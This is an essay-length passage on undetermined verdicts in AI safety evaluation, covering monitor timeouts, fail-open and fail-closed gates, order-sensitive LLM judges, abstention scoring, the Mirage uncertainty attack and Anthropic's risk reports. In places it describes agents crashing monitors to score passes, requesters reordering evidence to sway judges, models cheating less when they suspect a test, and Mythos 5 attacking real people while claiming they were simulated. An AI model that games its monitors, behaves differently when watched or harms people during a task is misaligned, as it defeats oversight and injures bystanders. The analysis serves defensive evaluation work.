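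Some of the safe verdicts also show little about how the agent would respond to an attack. In 543 of the safe runs, the records do not confirm that the agent encountered the malicious instruction, and in 489 of these it had bypassed the file, page or tool that contained it. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the unsafe rate without these runs and the undetermined ones, which is 75.8%. The 68.0% rate measures how often a planted attack leads to unsafe behaviour, while the 75.8% rate is closer to how often an agent behaves unsafely once it has encountered one.

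### Who gains from a failed measurement

If undetermined cases count as passes, anyone who wants a good score benefits from runs that measure nothing. Bounite and Iklassov list this among the threats to a benchmark. For example, a defence that makes the server reject requests gets a better score, because each rejection counts as a stopped attack. A defence that adds unusual formatting to every message may cause rejections by accident, and a developer who sees a good result has little reason to look for them.

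Honest researchers are also likely to check bad results more carefully than good ones. If an agent they expected to be safe fell for every attack, they would look for a bug. But they may publish an attack success rate of 0% without reading a transcript, because it is the result they hoped for. Over many experiments, they then tend to correct the errors that make a system look dangerous and miss those that make it look safe.

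An agent can benefit too. If a monitor records a pass whenever it crashes, an agent can pass by learning to crash the monitor, for example by writing an enormous log file. Rewarding the agent for passing during training would encourage it to learn this.

The simplest safeguard is to publish the number of undetermined cases beside every rate, so that readers can work out the range of possible values. A benchmark's operator can also set a limit in advance, such as 5% undetermined, and withhold any rate that exceeds it until the faults are fixed. The rule for rerunning cases should not depend on whether the result was welcome, because a researcher who reran only the unsafe cases could turn some of them safe by chance. When Zhou and colleagues resumed an interrupted batch, they kept existing records only if they had a definite verdict, whether safe or unsafe.

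These safeguards work only if the software can detect that something went wrong. Bounite and Iklassov note that a response cut short without an error message leaves no trace, so it would still count as a failed attack. A tester can find such faults by including a few cases where the correct result is certain, such as an attack that always works on an undefended agent. If that attack fails, the test is probably broken.

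### When letting undetermined cases through is right

An operator can still allow an action that a monitor could not judge, and when little is at stake, that is often the best decision. Allowing the action is separate from counting the case as a pass, which falsifies the record.

Suppose an agent sorts a company's meeting notes into folders, and its monitor times out on 200 of its 10,000 daily actions. About 1 in 1,000 actions puts a note in the wrong folder. Finding a misplaced note takes 5 units of work, and having a person review an action takes 1. If timeouts are unrelated to mistakes, letting all 200 actions through creates an expected 200 × 0.001 × 5 = 1 unit of work per day, while reviewing them all takes 200.

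Even a strong link between timeouts and mistakes would not change the decision. By Chow's rule, review is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 20%. The agent makes about 10 mistakes a day, so even if all of them caused timeouts, only 10 in 200 timeouts, or 5%, would involve a mistake.

The calculation changes if the agent can also delete the notes. With a loss of 100 instead of 5, review is worthwhile once the chance of harm is above 1%, and after a timeout that chance could be as high as 5%. The calculation also changes if someone can cause timeouts on purpose, because the rate of harm among past timeouts is then a poor basis for predicting harm after the next one. An operator who fails open should therefore limit the rule to actions that are easy to undo, and watch for a sudden rise in undetermined cases. The log should still record the 200 actions as undetermined, because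 if they appear as passes, nobody will notice when the monitor starts timing out on 2,000.

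## What happens when undetermined cases count as failures

An operator can also treat every undetermined action as a failure and block it. This is often right on a production server, but it stops a lot of harmless work or sends it to people for review, and it can leave a misleading record.

### The case for blocking

Suppose a coding agent tries to run a command on a production database and its monitor times out. Blocking a harmless command delays someone's work by ten minutes, but allowing a harmful one may permanently destroy the data.

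Under Chow's rule, the operator would weigh these losses by the chance that the command is harmful, but past timeouts are a poor guide to that chance if an attacker can cause them on purpose. The operator knows roughly how large the loss from a wrongful block can be, so blocking limits the loss without any assumption about the probability. Some developers reason similarly when they add safeguards to a whole model because they cannot rule out that it is dangerous.

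Blocking also means that an agent gains nothing by crashing its monitor. It exposes faults quickly, because developers complain when their commands stop working but not when a gate lets everything through.

The argument for blocking undetermined cases holds only if blocking leaves the system in a safe state. It doesn't if the blocked command installs an urgent security patch, or if the agent has already shut down the old server when the gate blocks the command that starts the new one. For sequences like the server replacement, the gate has to evaluate the whole plan before the first step.

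Even when it is right to block an action the monitor could not judge, the log should not record a fail. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, and the monitor finds a problem in 0.1% of them and cannot decide on 5%. If the log records both as fails, it contains 51,000 fails, of which only 1,000 (2%) are problems the monitor found. Counting undetermined cases as failures also distorts benchmark scores. The runs in which the server rejected every request would have had an attack success rate of 100% instead of 0%, and neither figure describes the agent. A company that uses Qwen3Guard in strict mode also blocks controversial prompts without having found them unsafe.

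### Seven judges and reordered evidence

A fail-closed gate blocks more actions when its judge is undecided more often. Bounite and Iklassov measured this for seven LLM judges on 98 consequential actions that agents proposed in simulated customer-service conversations. For each action, the judge received the policy, the conversation and the proposed tool call, and answered "allow", "block" or "ask" (meaning ask the user).

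The researchers then rearranged the parts of this evidence without changing their content. Six of the judges changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the actions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most stable, changed its decision on 7%. For the three most stable judges, every change was between "allow" and "block". Sensitivity to order is a security problem because whoever requests an action also assembles the evidence and can choose its order. Qwen3.5-9B did not allow 77 of the actions in the standard order, but it allowed 55 of those in at least one other order.

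To remove the requester's influence, Bounite and Iklassov designed a gate that shuffles the evidence three ways and asks the judge about each version. If all three answers agree, the gate adopts that answer. Otherwise it abstains and fails closed, so the action goes to a person or does not happen. The shuffles depend on fixed secret keys, so a requester cannot keep resubmitting an action until some order gets it approved.

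They estimated how often two independent evaluations of the same action would contradict each other, and how often the gate would abstain:

| Judge | Contradictions, one answer | Contradictions, three must agree | Abstentions, three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 1% | 38% |
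| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 1% | 57% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 39% | 2% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 1% | 65% |

Simple probability explains why the gate turns nearly all of the judge's inconsistency into abstentions. Suppose a judge allows an action in 90% of orders and blocks it in 10%. Two single answers contradict each other 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Three answers all say "allow" with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and all say "block" with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. Two evaluations that each require three matching answers therefore contradict each other only about 0.15% of the time, but each abstains 27% of the time.

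None of this measures whether the decisions were right, because the 98 actions weren't labeled with correct answers. A judge that allowed every action would never contradict itself or abstain. If the action in the example should be blocked, the gate still allows it 72.9% of the time.

Sorting the evidence into one fixed order also prevents the requester from choosing the order, and it requires only one call to the judge instead of three. But the judge's decision then depends on an arbitrary order. For 2% to 48% of the actions, depending on the judge, that decision differed from the one that most random orders produced. The three-answer gate tends to abstain on these actions, while a gate that sorts the evidence does not flag them.

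### The load on reviewers

At an abstention rate of 5%, the lowest in the table, an agent system that takes a million actions a day would require 50,000 reviews a day. At two minutes each, these take about 1,670 hours, a full day's work for about 208 people. At an abstention rate of 57%, the operator would need about 2,375 people.

The reviewers would also struggle to catch the harmful actions. If 1 in 1,000 of the undetermined actions is harmful, the 50,000 cases include 50 harmful ones. A reviewer who reads 240 cases a day would see a harmful one about every four days, and people are bad at noticing such rare cases. Dedicated reviewers may do better than the busy testers in Anthropic's experiment, but at the testers' rejection rate of 13.6% they would stop only about seven of the 50. The operator could avoid reviews by denying all 50,000 actions, but this would block 49,950 harmless ones.

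Sending fewer cases to the gate is usually better. All 98 actions in the experiment were consequential, but most agent actions are not. If only 1 in 20 of the million actions needs the gate, an abstention rate of 5% produces 2,500 reviews a day, enough for about ten people. The operator can also accept a majority of the three answers instead of requiring all three to agree. For the three most stable judges, this reduced abstentions to at most 1%, but 2% to 5% of decisions contradicted each other.

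A blocked action can also go back to the agent instead of to a person. Claude Code, for example, brings in the user only after a set number of blocks, so the agent can first look for another way to do the task. This avoids many human reviews when the agent has a safer option. It also gives the agent several chances to find a harmful action that the check allows, which is a reason to set the number low.

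### Combining checks when some are undetermined

The number of undetermined cases also depends on how the operator combines checks. Under Bhardwaj's rule for runs that must pass every check, a run fails if any check fails, and is undetermined if no check fails but at least one is undetermined. This matches the three-valued logic that Stephen Kleene developed in the 1930s.

Undetermined runs become more common as the number of checks grows. Suppose each check has a 2% chance of being undetermined, independently of the others, and no check fails. Then 11% of runs with six checks are undetermined, and 64% of runs with fifty checks are.

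The logic can also miss a conclusion that the evidence supports, because it uses only the verdicts. Suppose a log shows that an agent sent a confidential file to one of two outsiders, but not which one. The checks "did not send the file to the first outsider" and "did not send the file to the second" are both undetermined, so the combined verdict is undetermined too, even though the agent certainly broke one of the rules. A developer can fix this by adding a check for whether the agent sent the file to anyone outside the company.

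*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) applies the three-valued rule to records of what happened after an AI system or its gate made a decision. The protocol has separate signed records for the decision, the resulting instruction, the action and the observed effect. For example, a record that a gate sent an agent a stop instruction does not prove that the agent's software received it, and even if it did, the agent may not have stopped.

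Software then compares the records. Each comparison returns one of five results:

- satisfied: the records agree
- failure: a comparison fails, or a record explicitly reports a failure
- missing: a required record is absent
- not evaluated: the comparison could not run, for example because a record it needs is invalid
- indeterminate: the records do not settle the question.

The summary is "failure" if any comparison failed, "incomplete" if none failed but at least one has no definite result, and "satisfied" otherwise. A record of a failed delivery produces "failure", while a missing receipt produces "incomplete". The operator can still block the agent's next action in either case, and can tell from the log whether to repair the connection or look for the receipt.

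Such distinctions are easy to lose, even in software designed to preserve them. An outside developer built an independent verifier for the protocol, and its results matched 17 of the 18 expected ones. In the other case, the signing key had been revoked, so the verifier never checked the signature and reported "not evaluated" instead of the expected "pass". The project's records attribute the mismatch to an error in the expected result.

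Other systems combine verdicts differently. Qin and colleagues count an unavailable result as a failure in their engineering benchmark, and Barres and colleagues leave a whole run unscored if any check is undecidable. These rules can give very different success rates for the same 100 runs:

| Runs | Checks | Three-valued logic | Undetermined counts as failure | Run left unscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
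| 60 | all pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 20 | at least one fails, none undetermined | fail | fail | fail |
| 10 | one fails, one undetermined | fail | fail | unscored |
| 10 | one undetermined, the rest pass | undetermined | fail | unscored |
| Success rate | | 60% to 70% | 60% | 75% |

The 75% comes from dividing 60 passes by the 80 scored runs. It is higher than the true rate could be, because the rule drops ten runs that certainly failed. Counting undetermined runs as failures instead gives a valid lower bound on the true rate.

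Counting a missing result as a failure is fair if the system under test was responsible for producing it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains and tests models on short factual questions, counts an empty or truncated answer as an error. This is fair because a model that cannot answer is supposed to output "IDK" (I don't know). If the answer were missing because the server crashed, the same rule would penalise the model for a failure it did not cause.

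### What punishing "I don't know" teaches

Counting an abstention as a failure is most harmful when the score also trains or selects the system. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows this for models that answer questions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks in the paper's analysis, nine graded this way and one gave some credit for "I don't know".

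The same arithmetic applies to a judge. Suppose a developer tests a judge on 1,000 cases with known answers, and in 100 of them the log lacks the fact needed to decide the case. A judge that gets the other 900 right and abstains on these 100 scores 900. A judge that gets the same 900 right but tosses a coin on the rest scores about 950, with about 50 wrong verdicts. A developer who keeps the judge with the higher score will therefore keep the one that guesses when the log lacks the answer.

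The remedy is to take points away for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen confidence level. Answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p > t. To get the highest score, a system should therefore answer only if it is more than t confident. The penalty is 1 for t = 50%, 3 for t = 75% and 9 for t = 90%. (The paper prints 2 for t = 75%, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, the judge that tosses a coin scores 950 − 150 = 800, and the one that abstains scores 900.

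A scoring rule can also reward abstention instead of punishing errors. A later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), proposes an "open rubric", which puts the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so answering has the higher expected score only if p, the probability that the answer is right, is above t. A prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. Answering then has an expected score of 2p − 1, which is above 0.4 when p is above 70%.

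### Do models follow the stated rule?

A model might not adjust its behavior to such a rule, even a correct one. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 12 versions of small open models factual questions together with the scoring rule. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

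The models had therefore responded to the wording and ignored the number. Without the extra line, all 12 models scored worse at the 75% threshold than a model that always abstains. Poor knowledge of their own accuracy was only part of the cause. In a separate test, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, and they still barely considered the threshold when deciding whether to give it.

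Larger models do somewhat better. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they too scored worse than if they had always abstained. Still, if a developer tells a judge to return "undetermined" when it is less than 75% sure, a rise in abstentions does not prove that the judge is following the rule. The developer would do better to test the judge at several thresholds and check that it never abstains at a low threshold and then decides the same case at a higher one. In Moon's experiment, up to 40% of one model's answers failed this kind of check.

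### Would the penalty work for training judges?

These experiments tested models that answer questions, so we partly have to infer whether the remedy works for judges. The arithmetic carries over with two changes. First, the penalty for a wrong verdict must be more than 1 point for abstaining ever to be worthwhile, because a judge that chooses the likelier of two verdicts is always at least 50% confident. Second, misses and false alarms need separate penalties. To make a monitor pass an action only if the chance of a problem, p, is below 1%, the penalty for a miss has to be 99 points, since 1 − p is greater than 99p only below that threshold. To make it fail an action only if p is above 90%, the penalty for a false alarm has to be 9 points.

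Training a model to use such a rule is harder. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold, but the model did not respond consistently to thresholds outside its training data. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but it often disagreed with the rule it had learned from. Moon also cites work in which reinforcement learning led a model to abstain on everything. A judge that did this in a fail-closed gate would block every action or send it to a person.

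The labels are another problem because a judge handles some cases on which reasonable raters disagree, whereas a factual question normally has a right answer. If the training data gives only one rater's verdict, the penalty teaches the judge to abstain when it cannot predict that rater's verdict. The judge may still be confident about a disputed case because it has learned the rater's habits.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that training the judge to be accurate and leaving abstention to a separate threshold avoids some of these difficulties. But the judge's confidence still needs to be well calibrated for the threshold to work. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends testing calibration separately, with a score that rewards accurate probabilities, and reporting the result next to the abstention rate. In Moon's experiment, a threshold calibrated on one set of questions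 and applied to another did worse at the 75% level than telling the models that they could abstain.

### Uncertainty as a pretext for denying service

If "undetermined" leads to a denial or a long review, an institution can produce doubt on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to turn away a certain group. Because openly rejecting these applicants could attract a regulator's attention, the lender makes its model uncertain about them and sends them through a review so burdensome that many give up.

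The researchers built such an attack, called Mirage. It trains the model normally on most people, but for the targeted group it trains the model to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, with a little extra for the correct one. With C possible answers, the target probability for the correct answer is

ε + (1 − ε)/C,

where ε sets the size of the extra share. For a loan with two outcomes and ε = 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.8/2, or 60%. The model still chooses the right outcome, but if the lender reviews everyone below 70% confidence, the whole group goes to review.

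Checking accuracy does not reveal the attack, because accuracy hardly changes. Checking calibration does, because the model is right much more often than its confidence suggests. In the loan data, the researchers targeted applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model was about 94% accurate for this group both before and after the attack. The results for four datasets were:

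| Data and targeted group | Overall accuracy, before and after | Average calibration error, before and after | Calibration error at the targeted confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans: young applicants with low credit scores | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Income: married people in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 points | 9.2 points |
| Age from photographs: white men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 points | 32.9 points |
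| Objects in pictures: willow trees | 84.0%, 83.9% | 6.6, 18.2 points | 58.5 points |

The last column is the most informative because an average over everyone can hide a small group, and the targeted loan applicants were only 2% of the data. Even at their confidence level, the error was well below the 34-point gap between 60% confidence and 94% accuracy, probably because other applicants at that level were hard to classify.

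An outside auditor needs honest confidence scores to run this check, but the lender may not want to reveal its model. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that proves a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The lender commits to one model and proves that this model produced the scores for a set of test cases. The proof then shows whether the calibration error at every confidence level is below a public limit. This second step is needed because the false uncertainty is part of the model, so proving that the scores came from the model is not enough.

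The audit works only if the test cases include enough people from the targeted group. As the researchers removed these people, the attack became much harder to detect. An auditor who doesn't know which group to suspect therefore needs a broad set of cases. A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, since models can be badly calibrated by accident. The limit on calibration error has to suit the application, because the honest photograph model had a higher average error than the manipulated loan model.

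Computing time limits the method to small models for now. The proof took 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model but 333 seconds for the photograph model, which is tiny compared with an LLM judge. At that rate, an audit with 1,000 photographs would take almost four days on the laptop used in the tests.

The audit also covers only the model's scores, so it would miss a lender that has a perfectly calibrated model but delays some applicants' reviews. A regulator can check for such delays by comparing the length and outcomes of reviews across groups. The operator of a fail-closed gate can make the same comparison across its customers. If reviewers approve nearly all of one customer's undetermined actions but only half of another's, the gate is probably blocking too many of the first customer's actions, whether or not anyone intended it.

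## Releasing a model when danger cannot be ruled out

An undetermined verdict can apply to a whole model as well as a single action. Before releasing a model, its developer tests whether it could cause serious harm, for example by helping a beginner make a biological weapon. The model fails if the tests show it is dangerous and passes if they rule the danger out. If they do neither, the verdict is undetermined, and the developer still has to decide whether to release the model.

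A test rules out a danger only if a dangerous model would very probably have failed it. Developers can easily mistake an undetermined result for a pass, because in both cases the tests found nothing wrong.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model does harm on a share p of its tasks, and a tester checks n tasks drawn at random from real use. The chance of finding no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate of harm that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

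p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 95% confidence, a clean record therefore shows only that the rate is at most about 3/n:

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Harmful tasks this allows per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A limit of 0.3% may be good enough for an agent that files meeting notes, but it could allow thousands of disasters if the agent can delete production databases.

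The limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use. If a model misbehaves only in sessions that last for days, a thousand ten-minute tests would not detect it. The limit does not apply to attackers either, because they choose their inputs.

Tests of dangerous capabilities check whether a model can do something at all. A developer can't have a model build a weapon, so it uses proxy tasks that are easier than building one or are part of building one. If the model can't do an easy task that every route to the weapon requires, the developer can rule out the danger. But a model that solves the easy task may still be unable to do the hard ones. Once models improve enough to solve all the proxies, the tests can neither rule out the danger nor show that it exists.

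Even a model's failure at a proxy task is informative only if the testers brought out its full ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards, and the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026) lists shortcomings from its first year. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. Tests in one area were also not designed to establish the sixfold margin for scaling up models that the policy mentioned. Anthropic considered the resulting risk minimal, but said it had no technique for confidently predicting such a margin.

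### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without having settled whether it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached this threshold needed the company's stricter ASL-3 protections (for AI Safety Level 3) instead of its existing ASL-2 protections.

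Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the evidence. Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution. It reached firmer conclusions on related questions:

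| Model | Question | Finding | Protections at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Does it need ASL-3? | Ruled out | ASL-2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Does it need ASL-3? | Ruled out | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Does it need ASL-3? | Undetermined | ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Does it need ASL-4? | Ruled out | ASL-3 |

Sonnet 4, which came out at the same time as Opus 4, had also improved on Sonnet 3.7, but not enough to come near the threshold.

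As part of the precaution, classifiers checked users' messages to Opus 4 and the model's replies, and blocked some of them. This took extra computing power, which Anthropic called moderate, and sometimes blocked legitimate work. Biologists are the most likely to be affected, and Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. It also made the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy, harder to steal, for example by requiring two people to authorise access.

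Several choices limited the burden of the protections. Anthropic had begun preparing after the launch of Sonnet 3.7, before it knew whether the next model would need them, and had paid outsiders to look for ways around the new classifiers on the older model. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, so most users would never notice them. Anthropic could also keep testing Opus 4 after the release and remove the protections if they proved unnecessary.

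Having such a middle option changes the decision a great deal. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards has an expected loss of 1,000. Safeguards cost 5 and reduce that loss to 100, and withholding the model costs 60. If the probability of danger is p, the expected costs are:

- release without safeguards: 1,000p
- release with safeguards: 5 + 100p
- withhold: 60

Safeguards have the lowest expected loss for any p between about 0.6% and 55%, so the developer can be very unsure of p and still know what to do. Without the option of safeguards, the developer should withhold the model if p is above 6% and release it otherwise, and an estimate of "between 1% and 20%" would be too imprecise to decide between the two.

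This calculation assumes that the safeguards work. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that summer that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. A developer in that position pays for the safeguards and still bears some of the risk they were supposed to remove, so it has to keep testing the safeguards as well as the model.

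The finding that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 was also open to the objection that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 in enough detail. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that in the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, including tests that would give early warning. In May 2025, the policy had general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that changes go through a defined process with board approval. That answers the complaint about procedure, but Anthropic could be less confident that Opus 4 fell below a threshold it had defined only in general terms.

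Other developers have planned for inconclusive results. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological risk to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used alert thresholds to flag models that might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. Both approaches let a developer act before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous.

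### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

Anthropic's policy set a second threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks from misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and explain how it had reduced them.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. In the same announcement, it said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

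As in 2025, Anthropic took a precaution that its policy might not have required. But the recorded verdict changed from "not determined" for Opus 4 to "does not cross" for Opus 4.6, with the doubt appearing only in the explanation. A table of models that listed only the verdicts would omit that doubt.

Anthropic had tried out this kind of report a few months earlier in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk that actions by its misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came to a similar conclusion about Opus 4.6, although it found some of the supporting claims weak. It was confident partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

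Evidence from public use avoids the main weaknesses of a test record, because the tasks are real and there are millions of them. But it arrives only after the release and covers only harm that somebody notices. Several weeks without a major incident therefore don't rule out that the model has quietly inserted flaws into its users' code.

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. It now publishes regular risk reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models, along with a roadmap of safety goals. Version 3.1 clarified that the research threshold meant AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just the productivity of researchers. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable, request outside reviews of the risk reports. In May 2026, version 3.3 changed the threshold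 for novel chemical and biological weapons.

When evidence is doubtful, a risk level works better than a choice between "crossed" and "not crossed" because the level can rise gradually. But a "low" rating can be a well-supported finding or a guess, just as a 50% estimate can come from a hundred runs or from none. Readers also need to know how strong the evidence is.

### METR's reviews of the August 2026 risk report

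Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk.

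This was a light review, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto it but made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed before publication.

Whether this is a pass, a fail or undetermined depends on the question. The report fails if the question is whether its argument rules out dangerous misalignment, though the models could still be perfectly safe. If the question is whether the models are dangerously misaligned, the verdict is undetermined, but the review's best guess leans towards no.

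The weakness of the methods is a reason not to record a best guess of low risk as a pass, though someone could object that a best guess is all anyone ever has. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are high-risk, and a method rates every safe model "low". If it catches 90 of the high-risk models, 10 of its 910 "low" ratings are wrong, or about 1%. If it catches only 20, 80 of its 980 "low" ratings are wrong, or about 8%. A "low" rating looks the same in both cases, but the second method barely improves on the 10% chance of high risk that anyone would have assumed beforehand.

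Jurkovic and colleagues also attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and less to safeguards or to training that makes models behave well. That main reason for a low rating no longer applies once a successor model can do serious harm, though good safeguards might carry over.

A further difficulty is that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines four weaker claims to conclude that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour across the board. The report considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and separately based on the company's assessment of the current ones. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately bad training, and separately based on a review of the actual training process.

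Combining weak evidence is legitimate if the pieces are independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start out even and each piece of evidence divides them by three. Four independent pieces reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%. If all four depend on one assumption, such as that models behave in tests as they do elsewhere, they might count as no more than a single piece, which leaves a probability of 25%. The real evidence probably falls somewhere in between. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

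METR (2026) also found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated AI research. Anthropic gave METR much more access to private data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. A reviewer can therefore judge a model's risk to be low without determining whether the model has crossed the threshold.

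The dispute continued when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and again decided that its new model did not reach the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If this factor measures the same thing as the threshold, the best estimate is just below the threshold of 2 and the plausible range extends well above it. The result would be inconclusive under the interval rule that Bhardwaj uses for agents.

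### When the model suspects a test

All these assessments depend on how models behave in tests, and a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests many models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

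In the worst case, a model that suspects a test always behaves well, whatever it would do otherwise. Then only the 40 of 1,000 clean tests in which it had no suspicion would provide evidence, and the upper limit on the rate of harm would rise from 0.3% to about 7%. Even the 7% limit assumes that those 40 tests resemble real use, but they might just be the simplest tasks.

The worst case may be far too pessimistic. A model can consider that something might be a test without believing it, and it may behave the same way whatever it believes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) therefore distinguishes awareness of tests from "evaluation invariance", which means that this awareness doesn't change the model's behaviour. If a model is aware but invariant, its test results are still valid.

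Anthropic has measured awareness of being tested in some detail. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined transcripts from a behavioural audit, and a judge scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The results would be too favourable if the model became more careful in tests, and too harsh if it treated a test as a game with no real victims.

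A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can have a large effect on its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, and in some runs added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. The line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

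The result is tentative because it comes from one unusual task and a few days' work. If it holds more widely, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 only in obvious tests would underestimate its cheating about fivefold. The 34% could also be too low, because the model may have suspected a test even without the extra line. Like some other properties, this effect can only be found by comparing two kinds of run.

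A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a pass as evidence much more than it weakens a fail. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by getting malicious code into software they used. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

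A developer who dismissed every failure in which the model mentioned a simulation would have dismissed this one too, although the victims were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. Good behaviour under the same belief deserves less weight, because a model with bad intentions would have reason to fake it.

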